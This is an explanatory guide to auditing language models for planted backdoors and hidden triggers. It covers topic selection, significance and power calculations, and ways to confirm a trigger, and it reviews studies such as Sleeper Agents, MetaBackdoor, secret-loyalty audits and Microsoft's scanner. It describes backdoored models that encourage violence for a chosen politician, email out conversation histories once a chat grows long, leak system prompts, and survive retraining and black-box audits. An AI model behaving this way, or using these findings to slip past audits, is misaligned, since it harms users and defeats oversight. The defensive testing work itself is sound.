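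China's rules are a good starting point for choosing topics. According to CEIAS, providers must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and submit a test set of 2,000 questions. The keyword lists are secret, but the published standards name the categories they cover. Outsiders have also written long lists of sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a benchmark of 967 such topics from the German company Aleph Alpha, on which models from three Chinese developers gave balanced answers only 17–41% of the time.

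The list of possible sponsors should include whoever built the underlying model. Many Western products run on Chinese open-weight models, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on such models struggled to remove official Chinese positions from them.

This list misses any sponsor the tester did not suspect and any interest the sponsor keeps private, such as a planned takeover. It can also miss indirect references. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen answered a factual question about Winnie the Pooh with a warning to use respectful language, apparently because dissidents use the bear to mock Xi Jinping. A tester who doesn't know the joke would leave the bear off the list. Native speakers who follow the country's politics can help identify such references.

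**The system's users and tasks.** The tester can also take topics from request logs, support tickets, customer lists and the documents the system retrieves. If a hospital uses the system to summarise patient records, the test topics should include diseases, drugs, insurers and the hospital's suppliers. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

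A list of topics drawn from usage logs focuses testing on behaviour that would harm actual users. It can also include narrow triggers that no outsider would think of, such as the company name in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding agent. However, privacy rules can require the logs to be anonymised, which removes names that might be triggers. One solution is to remove only the names of private individuals and keep those of organisations.

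A list of topics drawn from usage logs misses anything users have not yet asked about, including topics that only future customers will raise. A sample of the logs may also miss rare topics. If an input filter blocks some requests before the system logs them, the list will lack the topics the filter was set to block.

Testers can take topics from a neutral classification, such as a library's subject headings or an encyclopedia's categories, without any theory about who might have tampered with the model. Similarly, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) asked a language model to write 518 groups of ten prompts covering a broad range of ordinary requests. They didn't tell it that any trigger existed, though they themselves specified a few groups near known triggers. They used the same prompts to examine models with many different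 hidden behaviours.

One method compares a model's internal activity with that of a second model trained to imitate it on harmless text. A large mismatch suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quote when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the real trigger had a mismatch 204 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. A white-box tester can therefore get a faint signal from a topic that is only close to the right one, while a black-box tester would usually see nothing because a near miss does not produce the quote.

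A neutral list is usually too broad to include narrow triggers. It may have a heading for new religious movements but no prompt that names Falun Gong. It can also include the right topic in the wrong form, since mentioning Harry Potter was not enough to activate that model. Another of their models expressed a political slant only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A list that has one topic per prompt would never combine those two conditions.

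The size of the list also limits how small an effect the tester can find. Giving all 518 groups the 250 runs that CrowdStrike used for each combination would take 129,500 runs, not counting controls. Twenty runs per group would take 10,360. With 20 runs, the tester would easily notice a 45% refusal rate, which would mean about nine refusals, but could not detect a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, which would mean five or six flawed answers instead of four.

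A sensible plan is to screen the neutral list with a few runs per topic and save the long tests for topics that matter to both a plausible sponsor and the system's users. For a coding assistant used by a power company, these might include the names of the company's control systems and the countries where it operates. Any topic that stands out in the screening should be retested with new prompts, because some of the highest results in a long list will be high by luck.

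## Reading the results: when a difference is real and what a clean round shows

A test round produces rates, such as the share of insecure answers for each topic, and some of them will differ from the control. The tester first has to check whether chance could explain a difference, and then whether something other than the suspected trigger could. A round that shows no clear difference needs the same care, because it may have missed the trigger.

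### One difference among 120

CrowdStrike's Tibet result is a useful example because it is close to the limit of what chance produces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of runs with the Tibet prompt, or 68 of 250. CrowdStrike reports the baseline only as a rounded 19%, which could mean 47 or 48 of 250 runs, and the calculation below assumes 48.

The usual test divides the gap between two rates by the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

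*z* = (*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)/√(2*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the rates without and with the suspected trigger, *h* is the rate across all runs, and *n* is the number of runs in each condition. For Tibet, *z* is 0.080/0.038, or about 2.1. If the added words had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 3% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

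A p-value of 0.03 would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only this prompt, but it tested 121 combinations, which allows 120 comparisons with the baseline. Even if no addition had any effect, about six comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004 (*z* of about 3.5). To pass it, the Tibet prompt would have needed 83 vulnerable answers instead of 68. CrowdStrike reports no p-values and mentions no correction.

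The 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong is much stronger evidence. With 250 runs per condition, comparing it with even a 5% refusal rate would give a *z* of about 10.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. If ten of the 120 comparisons had p-values below 0.004, the tester could flag all ten. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a first screening, because the tester will retest the flagged results. Both corrections have to include every comparison the tester made.

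A test can also miss a real effect. Its power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (*z<sub>α</sub>* + *z<sub>β</sub>*)² × [*h*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) + *h*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>)]/(*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)²

where *z<sub>α</sub>* is the significance threshold and *z<sub>β</sub>* is 0.84 for 80% power. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, a single comparison (*z<sub>α</sub>* = 1.96) takes about 410 runs per condition. With the correction for 120 comparisons (*z<sub>α</sub>* = 3.53), it takes about 1,000. A baseline of 48 out of 250 would raise these figures to about 430 and 1,050.

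With 250 runs per condition, CrowdStrike had about a 59% chance of detecting an effect of this size in a single test, but only about a 9% chance after the correction. The Tibet result's failure to pass the corrected threshold is therefore only weak evidence that Tibet has no effect.

A tester can save runs by running the baseline more often than the other conditions, because all 120 comparisons use it. With 5,000 baseline runs, each other condition needs about 620 runs instead of 1,000. The total falls from about 121,000 runs to about 79,000.

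### Repeated runs and related conditions

These calculations treat all 250 runs as independent, but CrowdStrike used 50 tasks and ran each one five times. A model that gets a task wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so repeating a task adds less information than running a new one.

The design effect measures this loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of answers per task and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same task. With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, and 250 runs give about as much information as 83 independent ones.

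The loss can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors (the usual measure of uncertainty) of results from Anthropic's models after grouping related questions. The standard errors tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and rose by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. The parallel prompts in a language test have the same structure, so the tester should treat all translations of a prompt as one group when calculating an overall score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same rule to paraphrases.

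Matched controls make up for some of this loss. Because each task appears both with and without the trigger, the tester can calculate the difference for each task and average them. A hard task is hard in both conditions, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary from task to task. With 50 tasks and an average rise of 8 points, *z* is about 2.3 if the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 1.4 if it is 40 points. CrowdStrike published only totals, so an outsider can't tell which is closer to its result.

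New tasks usually help more than repeated runs. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies widely, answering each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. No number of repeats can reduce the variance by more than two-thirds. Relying on very few tasks is also risky. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and reports that, with only 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have a real rate of 8–12%.

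Pooling related conditions makes it possible to detect smaller differences with the same runs. If ten of CrowdStrike's combinations mention Tibet, each with a different type of organisation, the tester could compare all 2,500 of those runs with 2,500 runs for the same organisations without Tibet. A rise from 19% to 23% would give a *z* of about 3.5, before adjusting for repeated tasks. Testing each of the eight places, groups and disputes on CrowdStrike's list this way would also reduce the comparisons from 120 to eight.

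A hierarchical model is a compromise between merging conditions and treating them separately. It moves each condition's estimate towards the average of related conditions, and moves it most where the data are weakest. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses them to separate the sources of variation in a score, which can help a tester decide whether to add tasks or repeats.

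However, this kind of pooling can hide a narrow trigger. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a test for one effect in nine cells. Analysed separately, six cells showed no meaningful effect and three were undecided. After pooling, all nine counted as showing no effect, and one of the undecided cells had moved furthest towards the average. Pooling is reasonable if the cells are alike, but a backdoor that works in only one cell also looks like a noisy outlier, and pooling will shrink it towards the average in the same way. Testers should also check the unpooled rates and read the answers from any cell that stands out.

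### Confirming a suspected trigger

A difference that passes these tests still needs confirmation, first with fresh prompts. Screening many conditions and retesting only the highest also takes fewer runs than one large test. If a tester screens CrowdStrike's 121 combinations with 250 runs each, then retests the ten highest and the baseline with 700 new runs each, the total is about 38,000 runs, less than a third of the 121,000 needed for a single large test. A real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach the top ten about 95% of the time, and the retest would then detect it about 80% of the time, even after correcting for ten comparisons, so the overall chance of finding it is about 76%.

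The tester then changes one feature of the prompt at a time. For the Tibet prompt, the tester could name another mountainous region in one version and replace the industrial control system with a booking system in another. Replacing words is better than deleting them, because deleting them also shortens the prompt, and length can itself be a trigger.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted such a trigger in a small open model, which gave a chosen answer when the input had at least 90 tokens. To find out what the model was responding to, they used short inputs and changed the position numbers that a language model attaches to tokens. Adding 40 or 80 to every number left the rate of the chosen answer at 24.2%, about the rate at which that answer was correct anyway. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%.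 Adding 50 blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The model was therefore responding to the distances between the tokens it used rather than the total number of tokens in the input. This experiment required access to the weights, but a tester with only an API can still change a prompt's wording, length and order separately.

Running the same prompts on another model helps to rule out a badly designed test. If several unrelated models also write worse code for the Tibet prompt, the prompt may simply be harder. The comparison model must be independent of the first. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and it often had stronger biases than the original. Agreement between those two models is weak evidence of whether the prompt is at fault. Checking that the effect is larger in one model than in another takes about twice as many runs per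 condition, because both differences are uncertain.

Finally, the tester looks for the narrowest condition that still produces the behaviour. If a prompt of 16 sentences triggers the behaviour, the tester can try each half separately, keep the half that still triggers it, and repeat. Four rounds of halving leave a single sentence. If neither half works alone, the trigger probably needs something from both, and the tester can replace one sentence at a time. Each step takes only a few runs when the activation rate is near 100%, but hundreds when the effect is as small as the one for Tibet.

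A weak effect can mean that the tester is close to the trigger but hasn't found it exactly. Wen and colleagues trained another model to reveal its system prompt at 64 tokens or more. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. So it makes sense to keep changing the prompt in whichever direction raises the rate. They also built a backdoor meant to require both a rare two-letter string and a long input. In one version the string alone sometimes activated it, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the length condition.

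### What the operator does next

The operator should first limit the damage the system can do. For an agent, this means removing tools or requiring a person to approve each action, which Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* also recommends. If the behaviour is serious, the operator can switch to another model during the investigation. A filter that blocks the known trigger may help for a few days, but it won't stop variants the tester hasn't found.

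The operator also needs to save the exact model version, settings and transcripts before anyone changes the system, and send them to the developer. The operator can search past logs for the same condition to find out whether real users have been affected and who needs a warning. If the behaviour disappears with a clean system prompt or different serving software, the operator may be able to fix the problem without changing the model.

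The trigger a tester finds is often only an approximation of the real one. Training the model to behave well on that approximation may leave the real trigger working, as in *Sleeper Agents*. A repeat of the original test will still come back clean, because the approximation no longer produces the behaviour.

Ordinary further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Wen and colleagues took a model that leaked its system prompt and trained it to sort news articles by topic. It still leaked the prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. It sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem.

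If the developer retrains the model, the tester should keep some variants of the trigger secret from the people doing the training, and use only those to check the result. Even then, it is safer to replace the model with a version from before the suspected tampering, if one exists.

### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent runs and never sees the harmful behaviour. If its true rate is *q*, the chance of this is (1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *q* ≈ 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean runs, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the behaviour appeared once in the 300 runs, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

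This limit holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs came from 60 prompts with five repeats each, and the model always gave the same kind of answer to the same prompt, the tester would have only 60 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 5%. The limit also rises from 1% to 2% if the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, as one judge did with Japanese answers in the joint government test.

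The limit also applies only to inputs like those the tester sampled. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model then always misbehaves, *q* is 0.1%, well within the limit. The 300 clean runs would give the tester an accurate picture of the system's average behaviour but almost no information about what it does when the trigger is present.

### How many combinations a round reaches

A plan with 24 dates, 12 languages and 40 topics has 24 × 12 × 40 = 11,520 cells. Most testers can't run enough prompts in all of them, but they can cover every pair of values with far fewer cells.

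The smallest plan that covers every pair has 960 cells, one for each combination of date and topic. To choose the language for each cell, the tester numbers the dates, topics and languages from zero, adds the date's number to the topic's number, and takes the remainder after dividing by 12. For example, date 5 and topic 10 add up to 15, so that cell uses language 3. Every language then appears with every date and with every topic.

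These 960 cells are 8.3% of the full set, so a trigger that needs a particular date, language and topic together will usually fall outside them. When a cell contains the trigger, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *r* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*r*</sup>, where *a* is the activation rate. The table assumes ten runs per cell (9,600 in total), an activation rate of 15%, and behaviour that never occurs without the trigger.

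| What the trigger needs | Cells that contain it | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One date, one language or one topic | 24 to 80 | almost 100% |
| A date and a language | 3 or 4 | over 99% |
| A language and a topic | 2 | 96% |
| A date and a topic | 1 | 80% |
| A date, a language and a topic | 0 or 1 | 7% |

Testing the right cell is harder than detecting the behaviour in it. Doubling the runs per cell from 10 to 20 raises the chance of seeing the behaviour in the right cell from 80% to 96%. But the tests still cover only one in 12 of the three-part combinations, so the chance of detecting it overall rises from 6.7% to just 8%. Running 9,600 different cells once each would give an overall chance of 12.5%, or 83% if the activation rate were 100%.

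Spreading the runs this thinly works only for behaviour that is alarming even once, such as an agent emailing a password to a stranger. It would not work for vulnerable code that appears in 19% of ordinary runs, because the tester could not tell a triggered flaw from a normal one.

The tester can also cover all 11,520 cells in 12 monthly rounds by adding one to the language number each round to test a new set of 960. This assumes that the model stays the same all year and that the trigger's date, language and topic are on the lists.

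The second assumption is usually the weaker one. A list of 24 dates has about a 2% chance of containing a randomly chosen day from a three-year period. If the trigger also requires a particular language and topic, both on the lists, a single round of 960 cells has about a 0.2% chance of including the right combination.

A clean round should therefore change the tester's mind only slightly about narrow triggers. Suppose the tester puts the chance of a three-part trigger whose parts are all on the lists at 1% before testing. If a round has a 6.7% chance of finding such a trigger, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.93%. The same result is strong evidence against a trigger that depends on only one listed topic, if the prompts use the topic in the right way.

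### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

Researchers have several ways to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting to see it often enough to count. These methods can considerably reduce the number of runs needed, but most of their assumptions fail for a planted trigger.

The first source of rare behaviour is randomness in the answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful answers. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%.

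Sampling each prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it had made each answer:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ *b<sub>i</sub>* × *P*<sub>original</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*P*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

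Here *k* is the number of samples, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if answer *x<sub>i</sub>* is harmful and 0 otherwise. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely in the unsafe version as in the original, the estimated rate in the original is 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires the model's weights.

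Each estimate applies to one exact prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ordinary ways, the rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million on Llama 3.1 8B, but one rewording of it had a rate of 28%. If ordinary rewording can change the rate this much, even a correct estimate near zero for a prompt without a trigger is a poor guide to the rate for the same prompt with a trigger added.

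Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk of harmful outputs across many more prompts than they had tested. They estimated the chance *P* that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *P*). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

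Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they differ. Even if the assumption holds, a forecast that is accurate for accidental failures could miss a backdoor. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger with an activation rate of 50%. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. If the sample doesn't include it, the ten highest scores all come from prompts without the trigger, and the line through them gives no basis for predicting a sudden jump to 50%.

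*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which testers can use without the model's weights because it needs only prompts and replies. The paper uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. RareTrap starts with 1,000 artificial prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest replies, and generates variations on them that also produce long replies. It then keeps the top 10% of those, and repeats the process until many replies reach the target length. Each step multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

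For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 calls. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two replies that long, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 calls gave a rate of about 1.3%. For some open models, 200 calls were enough because the behaviour was so common.

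Changing how RareTrap generated its artificial prompts shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. Their checks against random sampling also covered only four combinations of model and behaviour.

RareTrap works because a prompt that produces a fairly long reply is often close to one that produces a very long reply. Many backdoors don't respond gradually like this. If a password has eight characters, a prompt with seven of them may get a completely normal answer, so the method can't tell that the prompt is close. It might do better with triggers that still partly work when the input is nearly right, such as when a phrase is damaged or the input is slightly shorter than the trigger length, but Eshra and colleagues did not test it on backdoors.

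Searches designed to find failures can uncover a trigger that random sampling would miss, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't reveal its probability. If a tester tries 50,000 deliberately strange prompts and one makes an agent leak a password, the rate among users could be far below 1 in 50,000. The leak still deserves investigation, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

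### Triggers outside date, language and topic

A test plan can cover dates, languages and topics and still miss a trigger that depends on something else, such as input length. Wen and colleagues planted backdoors in four small open models that responded to any input above a certain length, to a range of lengths, or to one exact length. All three types activated more than 96% of the time. The text can be ordinary, so there is no suspicious word to find. A defence that removes unusual words lowered the activation rate only to 90.5%, and it did so because removing words made the inputs shorter.

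A conversation can set off a length-triggered backdoor just by growing long enough. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model was supposed to email the conversation history to an outside address once the conversation reached a certain length. It wrote the email command with the correct history, judged by the first 30 tokens only, in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700, and 75% of 32 trials at 700 or more. With only 32 trials, the last rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%. Even so, a test round of short, single questions would almost certainly have missed this backdoor.

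Testing for a length trigger is fairly easy once the tester thinks of it. The tester sends the same request at, say, 100, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, padded with harmless background text. For agents, the tester can hold long, ordinary conversations and check the tool calls throughout. If a trigger is active above some threshold length, one long enough test can find it, just as one late enough date can find a trigger that is active after a threshold date. A trigger that is active only at an exact length is much harder to find. Models may also do worse on long inputs for ordinary reasons, so the tester has to measure that effect in other models before blaming a backdoor.

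A length trigger can also be mistaken for another kind of trigger. The same request can take many more tokens in Telugu than in English, so a length trigger may look like a language trigger. Adding background text to the English prompt until it has as many tokens as the Telugu one would separate these two explanations. A long list of project files could also make a length trigger look like a topic trigger.

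Other possible triggers include the tools an agent has, the user's writing style, the account's region, the type of file attached and the number of turns in the conversation. A tester can add any of these to the plan, but each addition leaves more combinations untested. With six input lengths as well as the dates, languages and topics, the plan has 69,120 cells. Testing 960 suitably chosen cells can still cover every pair of values, but that is only 1.4% of the total.

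## What testers have found when triggers were planted

When a test round finds nothing in an ordinary product, nobody can tell whether it missed a trigger or the model had none. Researchers therefore plant triggers in a model and try to find them with the method they want to judge. Only this kind of experiment directly measures the method's detection rate, which is the share of planted triggers it finds. Researchers can also run the method on untouched models to count false alarms.

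The measured rate may not apply to real triggers, because planted ones can be easier to find. Researchers mostly use small models and quick fine-tuning, which can leave side effects that a careful attacker would try to remove. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the year-triggered backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Their models still wrote vulnerable code in 41–70% of answers when the prompt gave no year. An ordinary security check would catch such a model without the trigger, so the researchers changed the design.

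Planted triggers can also be unrealistically hard to find. A researcher can choose a meaningless string that no user would type, whereas an attacker who wants a backdoor to activate in ordinary use needs a trigger that occurs there, such as a date or a customer's name. Conditional behaviour that nobody planned often appears across an even wider range of inputs.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which looks for mismatches between a model and a trained imitation of it, found planted behaviour more easily than existing behaviour. In eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Politically sensitive questions about China, put to two Chinese models that had not been modified for the study, scored only about 1 standard deviation above ordinary prompts in one model and about 5 in the other.

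### Looking for a planted loyalty through prompts

In the most detailed test of black-box auditing so far, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to one politician in three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). The model encouraged violence, sabotage or other serious harm if a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. It normally refused if the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician.

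To confirm that the loyalty worked, the researchers tested each model on 200 new conversations, written by a language model that had not written any of the training examples. The activation rate was about 70% at all three model sizes. The behaviour appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations when the politician was different, and in at most 1 in 40 when the extreme intent was absent.

They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five kinds of written probe. The first asked the model whom it served. The second supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and the third those of a pretend private note, both in the hope that the model would continue with a confession. The fourth left out the chat template, and the fifth let the model write the user's next messages as well as its own. Each probe had ten prompts, each run three times, for 30 replies per probe. The table gives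 the results for the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Revealing replies, by probe | Revealing replies, all probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activating condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% | 5–17% |

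Even if none of 30 replies reveals anything, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, and possibly higher because the replies come from only ten prompts. Combining the five probes gives 150 replies per model and lowers that limit to about 2%.

The percentages are shares of replies, but an auditor needs only one convincing reply to start an investigation. At level 4, each of the three models gave between 5 and 9 revealing replies out of 150, and the untrained versions gave none. An auditor who read all 150 replies from any of the three models would have seen the evidence.

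Recognising this evidence is harder. A language model judged the replies first, and Lamerton and Roger then checked each one it flagged against the loyalty they had planted. They rejected 35 of the 106 flagged replies across all their written audits. Models often invent hidden loyalties when someone questions them this way, and a real auditor at level 4 could not make the same check because they would not know the true condition. The level 4 results are therefore better than the low percentages suggest, but worse than the number of models with at least one hit would suggest.

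The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model holds whole conversations with the model under test. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, a person reading the transcripts found no case of the loyal behaviour. Petri's automatic scores could not separate the loyal models from untrained ones at level 4 either.

At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of the correct politician, and the behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits without the loyalty training and 40% with it. With 20 audits of each version, that difference could be due to chance, but an auditor could not have used the score to identify the loyal model. A very small model may be easy to persuade to help any extremist.

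Swapping the politician's name helps distinguish loyalty from compliance, because a merely compliant model should help every extremist about equally. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the real politician stood out from four substitutes on three of Petri's four automatic scores. In the written probes at level 5, 18% of 50 replies showed loyalty to the real politician, compared with 4–8% for each substitute. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so an auditor would want more runs before naming anyone.

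### Why knowing the condition was not enough

At level 3, the auditor knew the condition that set off the behaviour but still found nothing. That condition was only half of the trigger. The auditor knew that the user had to be an extremist who wanted to help a politician, but not which politician. A conversation about the wrong one gives almost no hint that the right one exists, because the model refuses just as an ordinary model would.

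Another weakness of the written probes was that they mostly asked the model to describe its loyalty, while the condition was a situation that the auditor had to act out. A model trained to behave a certain way in certain conversations may be unable to describe that behaviour accurately. The zeros therefore mainly show that the models did not report a loyalty when asked, and are weak evidence of how they would behave if an auditor acted out the right situation.

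Petri could simulate the situation, but it could only find the politician by trying names. At one name per audit, 20 audits would cover only 20 names. Testers therefore need a list of likely principals as much as a list of likely conditions, and they need to combine entries from both in the same conversation.

The loyalty was narrow because the training included examples in which the assistant refuses. When Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without those examples, its activation rate was similar, at 77%, but the behaviour spread to 19% of conversations about other politicians and 39% of those in which an extremist wanted to harm the chosen politician. For one other politician, it appeared in 9 of 17 conversations. The politicians with the highest rates tended to be politically similar to the chosen one. The automatic judge was less accurate on conversations about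 other politicians, so the true figure may be nearer 13% than 19%.

An auditor who guessed a similar politician could have found this broader loyalty by accident. The written probes would still have missed it, as they found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in this model either.

Diluting the planted examples with ordinary conversations did not remove the loyalty. When planted text made up 3.125% to 12.5% of the training data, the activation rate was 56–65%. The written probes at level 4 found one revealing reply in 150 for two of the three models and none for the third. Someone with access to the training data, which customers of a commercial product don't have, could have found the problem more easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations from each mixture. In the least diluted mixture, 5 of the 7 conversations it considered most concerning were planted, compared with 1 of 3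 in the most diluted.

### Finding a trigger when the objective is known

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and knowledge of the attacker's objective, which they consider indispensable. Testers of commercial products usually lack both. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and reported results for six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were as simple as the word "pls", and the main objective was to make the model comply with harmful requests.

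The testers' simplest search added one candidate word or fragment at a time to a set of harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. The candidates were 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most of the models, the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle. The training had made the models easy to jailbreak with all sorts of text, so a word that worked was not necessarily the planted trigger.

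Hughes and colleagues had the weights, but this search uses only prompts and replies, so a tester could run it through an API. Testing 12,000 tokens with ten requests each would take 120,000 replies. That might be affordable for a one-token trigger, but there are 144 million two-token combinations.

The researchers also tried two methods that use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would affect the answer. Both produced phrases that made the models comply, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A third method measured how much each token weakened the connection between the model's refusals and the weights that produce them. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

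Even the best of these methods failed more than half the time on backdoors that its developers consider crude, although testers had full access to the model and knew the objective. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe the same benchmark, adds that the benchmark includes a backdoor built to evade detection. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor itself.

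To choose between two downloaded models, an operator may only need to know which one was flagged as poisoned. If the operator has already been running the poisoned model, they also need to know the trigger so they can search past logs for it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, which starts without knowing the trigger or the objective, works in four steps.

The scanner first makes the model reproduce memorised training text. It gives the model only the markup that normally comes before a user's message, lets the model continue from there, and repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

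The scanner then removes duplicates and standard phrases from this text, groups similar texts, and keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and continues with those from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score:

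*L*(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

Here *A* is how much attention the model pays to candidate *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, *A* is often low for a trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. *H* measures the randomness of the model's output, which also tends to fall when a trigger is present. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains with the candidate present. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. A low total suggests a trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

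Finally, the scanner tests these ten candidates. To look for a backdoor with a fixed output, it adds each one to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and reports a backdoor if the answers become nearly identical. To look for insecure code, it uses 20 coding prompts, checks the answers with a program that finds vulnerabilities, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

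The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote vulnerable code. Both rates are well above the 42% in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, but the two studies count success differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues count any candidate that sets off the behaviour, whether or not it is the trigger they planted.

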